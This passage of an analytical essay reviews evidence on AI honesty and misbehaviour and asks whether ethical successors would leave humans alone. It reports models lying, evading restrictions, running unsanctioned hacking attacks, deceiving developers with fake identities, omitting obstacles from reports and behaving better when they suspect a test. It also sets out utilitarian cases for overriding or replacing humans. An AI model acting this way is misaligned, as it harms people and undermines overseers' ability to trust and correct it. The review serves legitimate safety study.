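Part of this second correlation may come from the scoring. If a model had no consistent belief about a question, Ren and colleagues did not count its answer as a lie. Suppose two models each lie on half of the questions they have beliefs about. If one has beliefs about 50 per cent of the questions and the other about 90 per cent, their lying rates will be 25 and 45 per cent. The more knowledgeable model looks less honest, although both are equally willing to lie. The correlation is still good evidence that greater capability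 does not make models more honest, but it is weaker evidence that it makes them less honest.

xAI's later models have not become steadily more honest. In its own tests, the company reported a MASK lying rate of 43 per cent for Grok 4 and 49 per cent for the reasoning version of its successor, Grok 4.1. Both rates are lower than Grok 2's, though xAI may not have run the test exactly as Ren and colleagues did.

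### The models of 2026

AI companies usually publish a system card with a new model, describing its abilities and the results of safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, which OpenAI released in September, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is much more capable and behaved better in most of the tests:

| Conduct in tests | GPT-5.6 Sol (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) |
|---|---|---|
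| Tried to get around a warning or access restriction | 64 | 19 |
| Attacked an off-limits service during a very hard hacking task | 55.4 | 0 |
| Caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase, in office work | 18.8 | 3.4 |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52 | 0 |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | 36 | 0.17 |
| Received a flag for severe misbehaviour in a simulated coding task | 0.135 | 0.063 |

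OpenAI chose tempting situations for most of these tests and ran many of them without its usual safeguards, so the rates are much higher than in ordinary use. It also ran most of the tests itself, though the figures for falsified data come from Apollo Research, an outside organisation that looks for deception in AI systems. Two Stanford researchers quoted by Fortune (2026) complained that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its tests.

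Another outside test gave the opposite result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave models difficult hacking tasks in a simulation that appeared to give them internet access by accident. It counted how often a model carried out an unrequested supply-chain attack, which means hiding harmful code in software that other people will install. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent. GPT-5.5, the oldest of the three, never did. For these tests, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking.

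In some runs Astra invented identities to deceive software developers, or used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did, but sometimes went ahead after an automatic reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra misbehaved much less when its instructions were clearer. In AISI results that OpenAI included in its card, it misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

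Skill may explain some of the difference between Astra and Sol. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in a separate AISI test, Astra took control of a well-defended simulated network in every completed run and Sol in none. If both models had attempted a supply-chain attack in 30 per cent of runs, but only one in five of Sol's attempts had succeeded, Sol would have completed attacks in 6 per cent of runs. Skill is probably not the whole explanation, because AISI says Astra also carried out a range of other unsanctioned attack activities more often than Sol. A more skilled system with the same bad inclination is still more dangerous to anyone living nearby.

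Oddly, Astra never attacked the off-limits service in OpenAI's test but often attacked other people's software in AISI's. OpenAI says its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions. The effect of that training seems to have carried over to one kind of situation but not reliably to the other.

OpenAI's next versions did not continue the improvement. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users accurately about its work, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, solved AISI's network test in a median of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI found that it behaved much like GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests and was more likely to omit known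 obstacles when reporting on its work, as quoted in the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Anthropic's results were also mixed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model had better coding, reasoning and scientific skills than Opus 5. It resisted prompt injection, in which outsiders hide instructions in material that the model reads, at least as well as Opus 5 did. As an agent without the usual safeguards, it helped with legitimate security work more often than any other model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests least often. Agreeing to more requests of every kind makes a model more useful, but it does not show that the model is better at judging which ones to refuse.

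Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Opus 5.5 as "low", up from its earlier rating of "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to greater uncertainty after Claude models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests, so the higher rating does not mean that Anthropic had measured a general decline in conduct. Anthropic released the next versions, Fable and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, according to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees with Anthropic that their misalignment risk is still "low".

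The results on sabotage have been better. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four leading models would sabotage AI safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. AISI found none with Astra either. But some of the models often refused to help with the research, which would also slow it down.

### Conduct that humans are watching

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test than when it believes the consequences are real. Apollo Research found references to a possible test in 41.1 per cent of samples of Astra's chain of thought at one setting, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5.5. Apollo therefore considered the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weak evidence about Astra's alignment. The news site Transformer raised the concern that Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass the tests.

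OpenAI checked for this in its simulated coding tasks. When it excluded every task in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer severe flags than Sol. This check is useful, but it can only detect suspicions that a model writes down. OpenAI also identified the misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought, and it says that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Astra may therefore have received fewer flags partly because it wrote less about what it was doing. This explanation is weaker for the off-limits service, because an attack on it would show up in the model's actions.

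Noticing a test can also make a model's conduct look worse. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation, and it may have attacked only because it thought nobody could be hurt. But OpenAI mentions earlier incidents in which other companies' models wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before acting outside their limits. AISI also found that models had acted without permission against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 may have had more runs, so these counts don't show which model was worse.

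Some misbehaviour outside such challenges has been much milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have, or bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or access token. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal effects.

Models' behavior under human supervision would be poor evidence of how they would behave without it, even if they never noticed they were being tested. The companies that make these models can monitor them, retrain them or switch them off. OpenAI found that telling Astra a monitor was reading its chain of thought could make it write a disproportionately short one. Successors living apart from humans would have no human supervisor and might be strong enough to ignore human objections.

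Much of what these tests count as good conduct is obedience to limits set by a company or user. An independent successor would have no such limits, so it would need some other reason to leave humans their land. Similarly, a soldier can follow every order and still be cruel to civilians once his officers have gone. The dictator game comes closer to testing the right kind of restraint because the other player has no power, but the points the models gave away were of no use to them.

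### Whether developers can train for good conduct

Even if intelligence does not make a model good, optimists can expect successors to behave well because developers can train them to. There is good evidence that training affects how models behave. Claude 3.7 kept cooperating when it reasoned, while the OpenAI and Google models mostly stopped. Ren and colleagues attribute better honesty scores to design decisions and fine-tuning (further training to shape a model's behaviour), and they partly improved honesty with fairly simple methods. Mazeika and colleagues adjusted one model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly, and the model's political bias fell, even in situations the adjustment had not covered.

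OpenAI's results with Astra may be the best evidence for the optimists. Astra tried to get around warnings less than a third as often as Sol did. OpenAI built the test after it had finished training Astra, so the model could not have learned the right answers in training. Greater capability might even help, because a model that understands instructions better can more easily tell what its users would object to.

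Companies have also shown some willingness to wait. OpenAI dropped a planned release when GPT-6.1 Astra did not behave well enough. Anthropic postponed training its next generation of models from November 2026 to January 2027, partly to improve its alignment standards first, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. These are short delays by two companies, and a rival that did not wait could still release a dangerous model.

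If AI systems behave well because of their training, peaceful separation depends on what their makers want and how well those makers can train for it. Someone who wanted an obedient or ruthless system could use many of the same methods. The evidence also applies less directly to posthumans who began life as ordinary people, because nobody would have trained them this way.

Developers would also have to train for situations they have not thought of, and the contrast between OpenAI's hacking test and AISI's shows how hard this can be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models become larger. Finally, developers can train a system to behave well only if someone can recognise when it behaves badly. Human testers can still recognise a fake identity or malicious code, but they might not recognise the harm that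 a much more capable system was doing, and could then reward it by mistake.

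## Whether better ethics would mean leaving humans alone

Even if developers learned to train AI successors that always knew what was right and did it, those successors would leave humans in peace only if that was the right thing to do. Good people do not always leave others alone. Someone who hears a child screaming next door ought to call the police, however much the neighbours value their privacy. The third premise of the ethical argument, that successors with truer moral beliefs would think they should leave humans alone, therefore needs its own defence.

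Successors with better ethics might not leave humans alone if they mattered more than humans and were entitled to take what humans have. They might also interfere if everyone mattered equally but humans were harming others, harming themselves, or using land that could do more good if used differently.

### Whether anyone could matter more than a human

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, a being has moral status if it or its interests matter for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog, but kicking a car wrongs only its owner. Some philosophers, such as Shelly Kagan, think moral status has levels, while others, such as Peter Singer, think it does not, according to Rethink Priorities' *Comparisons of capacity for welfare and moral status across species*. If Kagan is right, an equally painful headache matters more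 in a being of higher status.

Having high moral status is different from being morally good. Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, distinguishes improving a being's moral dispositions, such as its empathy, from raising its moral status, which gives it a stronger claim to help and to protection from harm. For example, hospitals do not give kidneys to the kindest patients first. Posthumans or AI systems could likewise be much morally better than humans without having higher moral status.

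Allen Buchanan, who co-wrote *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, doubts that any being could have a higher moral status than a person. By a person he means a being capable of practical reasoning, which can answer for its conduct and hold others to account for theirs. He treats personhood as a threshold, so giving a sheep a human mind would raise its moral status, but making a person cleverer would not raise theirs. The right to vote works similarly, since an 80-year-old citizen has no more votes than an 18-year-old. Buchanan's view explains why people who reason badly have the same right to life as people who reason well.

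Agar replies that there could be a higher threshold even though all humans are equal. He imagines a language school with introductory, intermediate and advanced Spanish classes. Students in the intermediate class vary a lot, but the school treats them alike until one improves enough to move up. Similarly, all humans might be in the intermediate class, and none might ever have come close to the advanced one.

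That is possible, but both philosophers would have to justify where they put the threshold for moral status. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that a theory has to do this because most of the properties that might give a being status come in degrees. Buchanan has a fairly good answer, because the ability to answer for its conduct determines whether a being can take part in making and keeping promises. It is hard to think of a further ability that would make a comparable difference.

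Agar thinks humans should expect to have difficulty describing a moral status higher than their own. If that status depended on a kind of reasoning, anyone who really understood the reasoning could do it, at least haltingly, and would already have the status. He admits that humans would have the same difficulty if no higher status existed, so he adds an argument from experience. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. He argues that practical reasoning can improve without limit, and that it would be surprising if there were no level above the human one.

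This is weak evidence. A rock has no status, so it hardly counts as a level, and that leaves only one step, from animals to persons, from which to predict another. An ability that can grow forever also may not keep producing new kinds of status, just as people gain a vote at a certain age but don't gain a second one as they get older.

In *Superhuman Moral Standing* (2026), Eric Schwitzgebel describes ways a being might matter more morally than a human. It might have far more of something that already counts, such as happiness, rationality or the capacity for friendship. He points out that people do not give extra moral weight to neighbours who feel more joy or reason better, so the being might need so much more of these qualities that it differed from humans in kind. Or it might have a capacity that humans cannot conceive of, as a sea turtle cannot conceive of cryptocurrency. If several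 different capacities give a being moral status, there is no clear reason to assume that humans have them all.

His other possibility is that nobody could say how many individuals a successor was. He imagines a mind that can split into a hundred copies and later merge again. It might deserve as much consideration as one person, a hundred, or some number in between, and there may be no correct answer. This would matter for any agreement to divide land by population, because a mind could split just before the count to claim a larger share. For the similar problem in elections, Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest making anyone who creates duplicates share their own voting power with them.

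A reader of Schwitzgebel's essay objected to ranking beings at all, because some religious traditions treat human dignity as a gift rather than a reward for ability. Successors who held this view would not consider themselves superior, though they might not think the gift extended to humans.

### What higher status would allow

In *Cognitive disability and cognitive enhancement*, McMahan (2009) uses the prospect of enhancement to examine why humans are inviolable, meaning that others may not sacrifice them for the general good. Agar explains that, in McMahan's view, inviolability comes in degrees. Many people would accept the deaths of a few workers at a nuclear power station if that were the only way to save a town. If it were right to sacrifice one innocent human to save a thousand, but wrong to sacrifice one posthuman to save the same thousand humans, the posthuman would be more inviolable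 than a human.

Higher status could instead mean having additional rights. The philosopher Dick Timmer distinguishes how strongly others must protect a being's rights and interests from which rights and interests count. A mind that could merge with others might have a right not to be merged against its will. Humans would have no use for this right, and it would not weaken any right they already have.

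Agar expects a difference in status that does weaken human rights. His posthumans are the successors optimists hope for, since they never abuse their power and treat humans exactly as humans deserve. He still thinks humans would suffer. Emergencies like the one at the power station are rare, but chances to gain something by sacrificing others are common, and people take them whenever the victims have lower status. For example, they kill monkeys in medical research but do not kill humans to cure other humans. Agar suspects that humans' position at the top protects them from such experiments. If so, they would lose this protection as soon as someone ranked above them, even though they themselves had not changed.

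He also suggests that posthumans might use humans to study posthuman diseases, or turn the matter in human bodies into material for thinking. Humans would not necessarily share in the benefits. Similarly, doctors would not treat a monkey for Parkinson's disease ahead of a human patient, even if other monkeys had died to develop the treatment.

Whether more ethical beings would leave humans alone depends on why it is wrong to experiment on humans. The usual explanation is that humans can run their own lives and can refuse to take part, which would still be true if greater beings existed. Agar rejects this explanation because of how people treat carrots and monkeys. Unlike humans, though, carrots cannot object to anything, and monkeys cannot discuss whether an experiment is justified.

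Douglas (2012) argues in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* that Agar makes a more basic mistake. Agar assumes that posthumans would always treat humans justly, but his evidence is how humans treat animals, which is often unjust. Douglas says the right comparison is with a world in which humans had only ever done to animals what morality allowed. Animals might be no worse off there than in a world without humans, particularly if morality required humans to compensate them.

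That is a strong reply, but Douglas also argues that it might be right to create posthumans even if they left humans worse off, because their own lives could be very good. He imagines a godlike observer deciding whether to add humans to a world of other animals. The animals would suffer for it, yet adding humans does not seem clearly wrong. Anyone who agrees has accepted that creating a more powerful population can be justified even when a weaker one is harmed.

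### Minds that gain more from the same resources

Successors could have stronger moral claims than humans even if no being had higher moral status than a human. Robert Nozick used this possibility to object to utilitarianism, imagining a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice than its victims lose. Shulman and Bostrom argue that digital minds could actually benefit this much, and call such minds "super-beneficiaries". They use "super-patient" for a being with superhuman moral status.

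They list nine ways in which digital minds might get more wellbeing from the same resources. Such minds could need few resources to run, think faster than humans, feel pleasures that no human brain can produce, or have wishes that are easy to grant. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one. But these advantages do not simply multiply, because a mind that runs twice as fast needs roughly twice the hardware.

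Digital minds could also reproduce very quickly. Suppose a government pays eight billion humans $10,000 each a year, and a million digital minds with an equal right to the payment start doubling in number every month. After 20 months there would be about a trillion of them. If the budget stayed the same, an equal share would be about $76 a year, which might keep a digital mind running but would not feed a human. Humans could therefore be left without enough to live on even if nobody attacked them or denied that they were equals.

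*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* objects that this conflates the size of a population with how well its members turn resources into wellbeing. A large population can outweigh humans collectively even if none of its members does this better than a human. The distinction matters because only some moral theories add up the claims of many individuals.

Shulman and Bostrom recommend a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans receive 0.01 per cent. A utilitarian would consider this almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. Humans would also do very well, since 0.01 per cent of the Sun's output is more than 200,000 times the light that reaches Earth. The compromise appeals to both sides while neither knows which will get its way. It is harder to defend to a utilitarian who already controls everything,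 because the last 0.01 per cent would produce more happiness if it went to digital minds too.

### The argument for replacing humans

Rueda (2022), in *Genetic enhancement, human extinction, and the best interests of posthumanity*, examines an argument that would make human extinction a moral duty. It begins with Julian Savulescu's principle that people who are going to have a child should have the one with the best prospects of a good life. Rueda applies the principle to humanity as a whole:

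1. Humanity is going to have descendants.
2. It ought to have the descendants whose lives would go best.
3. Posthuman lives would go substantially better than human ones.
4. So humanity ought to direct enhancement towards producing posthumans.
5. If wellbeing matters equally whoever has it, and ending the human line would increase the total, humanity ought to accept its own extinction.

Rueda calls the fourth step the Principle of the Best Interests of Posthumanity and rejects it for three reasons. Many people would refuse to take part, so two populations would probably live side by side, with a risk of serious conflict. The project would also be unfair to everyone who paid for it, especially since an asteroid or a nuclear war might prevent posthumans from existing. Finally, nobody knows what posthumans would value. They might even be dissatisfied with their own lives and want to replace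 themselves with something better.

These are good objections to starting such a project now, but the first two would do little to protect humans from posthumans who already existed. The costs of creating them would be in the past, and their arrival would no longer be uncertain. They could also report what they valued.

The possibility of further replacement would still matter, because posthumans who accepted the principle would have to apply it to themselves, and they might object to being replaced. The fifth step also assumes that humans would have to disappear to make room. If posthumans could live elsewhere, the two populations together would produce more wellbeing than posthumans alone, at least until both wanted the same land.

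### Four cases

Total utilitarianism requires successors to produce the greatest sum of wellbeing. A rights-based ethic forbids them to violate anyone's rights, even for a greater benefit to others. Susanne Burri, for example, starts from a person's capacity to shape her life by her own ideas of the good. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version of contractualism requires successors to follow rules that nobody could reasonably reject, judged by comparing individual complaints without adding them up. It differs from the view that morality is a bargain between self-interested parties, which Shulman and Bostrom describe as dangerously close to "might makes right".

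The table shows what each theory would recommend if humans and successors had equal moral status. Intervention means stopping or overruling humans, and replacement means taking what they need to live and giving it to others.

| Case | Total utilitarianism | Rights-based ethic | Contractualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans farm animals cruelly | Intervention | Intervention if animals have rights, otherwise separation | Separation, unless someone may object on the animals' behalf |
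| Humans might build a dangerous rival | Intervention, or replacement if nothing milder works | Separation until there is a real threat, then limited intervention | Intervention under rules that bind both sides |
| Humans refuse a cure | Intervention if it does more good than harm | Separation, for competent adults | Separation, for competent adults |
| Human land could support far more happy minds | Replacement | Separation | Separation if the minds do not exist yet, sharing if they do and need the land |

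Cruel farming seems the most likely reason for successors with better ethics to intervene in human affairs. A utilitarian successor would see humans confining tens of billions of animals for modest benefits. Its best response might be to sell humans cheap meat grown from cells, which would let them keep running their own affairs. But if humans kept their farms anyway, it would have to consider force. Contractualism is more tolerant only because it usually excludes beings that can't give and assess reasons, which many people would consider a fault in the theory.

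The case for intervention becomes stronger if the victims are persons. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine a company that makes a working emulation, Emma, from scans of thousands of human brains. While the company adjusts her by trial and error, she passes through states that resemble dreaming or psychosis. It then tests her by secretly placing her in virtual situations. They argue that making such a mind safe could easily involve wrongful destruction, deception and suffering, though they do not claim it must. If humans treated digital persons this way, all three theories would give successors a reason to intervene.

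Even ethical successors might not leave humans alone if humans could build a dangerous rival. Suppose there are a trillion successors, and humans have some chance of building a machine that would kill every one of them. If killing eight billion humans were the only way to prevent this, a utilitarian who counted all these lives equally would favour doing so once the chance exceeded about 0.8 per cent. The calculation would rarely favour killing, because inspecting laboratories would do far less harm, but it shows how little risk would be enough in principle. Under a rights-based ethic, successors would need evidence that particular people were creating a danger, and could use only the force needed to stop them. A contractualist could accept inspections, but not a rule that let successors inspect humans while building whatever they liked, because humans could reasonably reject it.

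Suppose successors offer a safe drug that prevents dementia, and some adults refuse it, putting only themselves at risk. Under most rights-based and contractualist views, the successors should accept that choice, as doctors already do when a competent adult refuses treatment. But courts in several countries have ordered blood transfusions for children whose parents objected on religious grounds. A successor that applied the same standard might overrule human parents quite often, because it would know of many more treatments. A utilitarian would consider secretly adding the drug to the water supply if the benefits outweighed any distress people felt on finding out.

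The theories disagree most about land. If digital minds each needed 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, the sunlight reaching Earth could run more than a million of them per living human, ignoring losses. Shulman and Bostrom say that a simple utilitarian view would imply transferring everything to super-beneficiaries and letting humanity perish once it was no longer useful. Utilitarians who care only about making existing people happy, not about creating more happy people, would reject this if the new minds did not exist yet, but once the minds existed, their happiness would count too.

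Under contractualism, minds that were never created have no complaint, but each mind that exists and faces deletion has one as serious as that of a human facing starvation. Humans could hardly insist on keeping luxuries such as golf courses in that case, but they could insist on a rule against creating billions of dependants and leaving others to support them. Shulman and Bostrom note that human societies would probably restrict births too if people could make a baby from garden waste every few minutes.

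### Reasons for leaving humans alone

Respect for self-government does not depend on humans making good decisions. An accountant may understand a client's finances much better than the client does, but is not entitled to spend the client's money. So this reason for separation holds even if successors know far more than humans, provided that humans can still understand their choices and answer for them. Adult humans can run their own lives, and the arrival of a cleverer being would not take that ability away. This makes them unlike toddlers, to whom an objector might compare them, because toddlers cannot yet run their lives at all. If Buchanan is right about the threshold, this ability is enough to entitle adult humans to self-government.

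Self-government, though, gives people authority only over their own lives, not over those of animals, children or digital minds in their power. It would also require successors to be careful about persuasion. A being that knew exactly which words would change someone's mind could get its way without force, and that person would be self-governing in name only.

Uncertainty about what is good for humans would give successors a weaker reason to leave them alone. Rueda cites Agar's idea that members of one species may rightly value experiences that have no value for another. A successor might find it pointless to spend three years restoring an old boat, and fail to see that doing so was part of a good life for a human. But Rueda points out that humans can learn what is good for existing animals by studying them, though they cannot study posthumans, who do not exist yet. Successors could likewise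 study humans, and could also ask them.

Posthumans or advanced AI systems might know that a person would be happier as a doctor than as a painter and still be unsure how much happiness matters compared with choosing one's own career. Learning more about the person may not settle that moral question. But if choosing is part of what makes a life good, the reason to leave humans alone is again respect for self-government rather than uncertainty.

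Successors might value variety for its own sake, or because a separate human society might preserve some insight they had missed. The second reason would hold as long as they could still make mistakes. Agar says even greatly enhanced beings would not know every morally relevant fact and could still err. Shulman and Bostrom also give hedging against moral error as a reason to set aside resources for humans.

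A successor could preserve much of human variety while keeping few people alive. Humans speak roughly 7,000 languages. Keeping one village of a thousand people for each language would preserve a great deal of variety with only seven million people, fewer than one in a thousand of those now alive. The successor might also interfere with the survivors to keep them different, for example by discouraging the young from learning a neighbouring language, much as zoos protect variety by controlling which animals breed.

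### Whether humans would recognise better ethics

Conservationists in southern Africa sedate rhinos and saw off their horns to protect them from poachers. A rhino presumably experiences this as an attack. Humans could likewise mistake an intervention by their successors for an attack, particularly if they couldn't understand the reasons for it. Agar describes how a being of lower status might notice that others kept making it suffer but not understand why this was justified.

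He thinks humans should defer to sincere beings with better moral judgement, just as he accepts that 0.999… equals 1 because mathematicians say so, even though it still seems absurd to him. But anyone with enough training can check a mathematical proof, whereas humans who deferred to successors about ethics would have to trust the successors' judgement and sincerity. Conquerors have often claimed, sometimes sincerely, to bring a higher morality.

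Even a stronger party that is right can look like an aggressor. In 1850, British warships entered Brazilian harbours and seized or destroyed slave ships. Many Brazilians regarded this as an assault on their country, with good reason, even though Britain was right about slavery. If successors broke into a company's computers to free a mind like Emma, the company would report a security breach, and its government might well call it an act of war.

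Humans could look for signs of good faith, such as successors following the rules they impose on others, explaining themselves, and choosing actions they can undo if they turn out to be wrong. None of these signs is conclusive, because a patient enemy could display all of them while it was weak, and successors with truer moral beliefs might be unable to explain an urgent intervention in terms humans could understand.

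Frightened humans might attack before they knew what their successors would do. Another reader of Schwitzgebel's essay argued that humans may destroy any being that threatens them, however far its mind surpasses theirs, as they have killed wolves. Successors that wanted peace would therefore have to consider how their conduct looked to humans as well as whether it was right. They might reasonably delay some justified interventions until they could explain them, but the victims would suffer for longer.

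## Whether successors would inherit human values

Successors that took care not to frighten humans would do so because of values they already held. The fourth premise of the ethical argument is that good values would survive from one generation of successors to the next. For that to happen, the earliest successors must first acquire such values, most likely from present humans.

Value transfer is the passing of values from a population to the successors it produces, by upbringing, design or training. It takes three steps:

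1. The makers choose which values to pass on.
2. They get those values into the successor.
3. The successor keeps them and passes them on to its own successors.

Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed. A company could choose obedience to its customers as the main value for its AI systems, instil it perfectly and make it last for a thousand years, but people who were not customers would have no protection. Choosing good values is also hard because people disagree about values and cannot fully describe their own, and few could, for example, list everything they would refuse to do for money.

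### Parents and children

Human families have the longest record of passing on values. In *The Transmission of Political Values from Parent to Child* (1968), M. Kent Jennings and Richard Niemi compared the views of 1,669 American high-school seniors with those of their parents. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match, the similarity was 0.47 for party loyalty, 0.34 for racial integration of schools and 0.29 for prayer in schools. It was 0.13 for whether an elected communist should be allowed to take office, and 0.05 for whether people should be free to make speeches against religion.

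Teenagers' survey answers are rather unreliable, so parents and children were probably more alike than the results showed. But children resembled their parents most in party loyalty, which families often talk about, and least in tolerance of unpopular minorities, which is closer to what humans would need from successors. Twin studies also suggest that some of the similarity in political attitudes comes from shared genes, which posthuman parents might alter and AI systems would not have.

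Values can also change a great deal over a few generations. When Gallup asked Americans about marriage between black and white people, 4 per cent approved in 1958 and 94 per cent in 2021. Some people changed their minds, but many of those who approved in 2021 were the children and grandchildren of people who had disapproved.

A society's values can persist even when children only weakly resemble their parents. If the similarity in party loyalty between parent and child (0.47) multiplied with each generation, it would fall to about 0.02 after five. Yet people still think murder is wrong, as their ancestors did five generations ago, because children also learn from teachers, friends, laws and books. The children of immigrants usually speak the local language for the same reason. Posthumans who grew up in a separate society would have fewer of these influences than those who grew up among humans,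 so peaceful separation could weaken the transfer of the values that had made it possible.

### What enhancement would add

Enhancement could change values directly by changing what people are able to feel. Parents might choose a calmer child, and that child might later choose children who felt no fear or grief. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel imagines someone who upgrades their brain carefully, accepting only changes that seem good to them and letting friends undo any that go badly against their shared values. Goertzel still expects the resulting mind to have values radically different from present human ones. Each version may be acceptable to the one before it but bizarre or outrageous to a distant ancestor.

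Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, doubts that anyone can predict the morally important traits of posthumans before they exist. He defines posthumans by their independence rather than their abilities. They are descendants of humans, in his wide sense of the word, that technical change has enabled to function and multiply outside the network of people, languages, cities and machines that humans depend on. Roden calls this a disconnection. Many technologies might cause one, and the only sure way to learn whether a technology can is to build it. He therefore expects the traits of posthumans to emerge during the disconnection, so nobody could work them out from the conditions at its start.

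For example, he describes posthumans who share thoughts without language and might lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence can express. It is hard to see how such beings would keep a treaty or teach their children to keep it.

Roden allows that humans might come to understand posthumans. Once one disconnection had happened, people could start to predict others like it. Disconnection might also be gradual, and some individuals might be able to communicate with both sides. He also concludes that people who want to evaluate posthuman lives have an interest in creating posthumans or becoming posthuman themselves. That would provide the evidence, but possibly too late to use it, because humans could not undo the experiment if posthumans turned out to be hostile.

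Roden's argument is weakest for the first enhanced people, who might differ from their neighbours only by having better memories and longer lives. Others could observe their behaviour before anyone went further. The argument is stronger for successors that could live entirely apart from humans, because by his definition they would already have disconnected. Humans would therefore find it hardest to predict the values of the successors they hoped would separate peacefully.

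### Why training can miss its target

An AI system has no childhood or inherited instincts to fill the gaps in its training. Developers shape its values mostly with examples and rewards, and the same examples can fit several goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program to play a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still played skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. The researchers could not have detected from its training scores that it had learned to pursue something other than the coin, because both goals had led to the same place. Good behaviour in training would likewise not show whether an AI system cared about people or behaved well only because they could switch it off.

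Even a nearly correct set of values might be disastrous. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines a mind that has almost all human values and lacks only a dislike of doing the same thing over and over. It might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time, a future that humans would consider almost worthless.

The effect of losing one value depends on how values combine. Suppose ten things make a future good, and each gets a score between 0 and 1. If the future's worth is the average of the scores, dropping one score to zero lowers the worth by at most 0.1. If it is the product of the scores, a single zero makes the future worthless. Yudkowsky's example is closer to the second case.

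In her counterarguments to the case for AI risk, Grace replies by comparing human values to human faces. Like values, faces are complicated, and leaving out the nose would ruin one, but programs that learn from photographs don't usually leave out noses. This is good evidence that machines can learn a complex human standard without anyone writing it down. However, those programs produce typical faces. A program that searched all possible images for the one it rated most face-like might produce something no human would recognise, and a successor trying to create the best possible future would be searching in that way.

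Humans who lived apart from their successors would need them to care about the lives of weaker beings and their right to run their own affairs. Successors could lose most other human values, including a sense of humour, a love of music and a dislike of repetition, without harming humans, but losing this concern might be enough to end the separation.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to do one bad thing can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws. When they then asked it about other subjects, it sometimes recommended violence to make quick money or argued for wiping out humanity. A model trained on secure code did not change in this way.

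The best-known figure overstates the effect. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the model gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions chosen in advance, it did so 6 per cent of the time.

One explanation is that a model learns from human writing to imitate many kinds of characters, and training it to harm users in one way makes it act more like a harmful character in general. The original experiments give this some support. When the user in the examples asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class, the training did not cause broad misalignment, even though the code had the same flaws.

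Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the GPT-4o result and tested 12 open models, which anyone can download and retrain. Only two became misaligned in both training runs, and three more did in one. Those two were among the largest, with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Models that started out better behaved also tended to deteriorate more. Neither finding is reassuring about future systems, which might be larger and better behaved at the start.

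But Schreiber and Goldstein also found a simple remedy, which is to stop training early. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, the model had learned at least 90 per cent of the coding task before it began to misbehave elsewhere. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report less encouraging results. They tried several training schedules on one model, and none taught it the narrow task equally well while making it behave much better on other questions.

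Some of the misalignment may have little to do with the harm in the training examples. *Position* (2026), a paper on the need for stronger evidence in misalignment research, reports that 5.9 per cent of a model's coherent answers were misaligned after training on harmless but unusual artistic preferences, and 4.5 per cent after training on crude toilet humour. The rate in an earlier experiment with insecure code was 4.0 per cent. Zhang and colleagues used chemistry answers that people had posted on a public website. Even the most popular answers caused some misalignment, though the least popular caused more. Further training on any subject may partly undo a model's earlier training in good behaviour.

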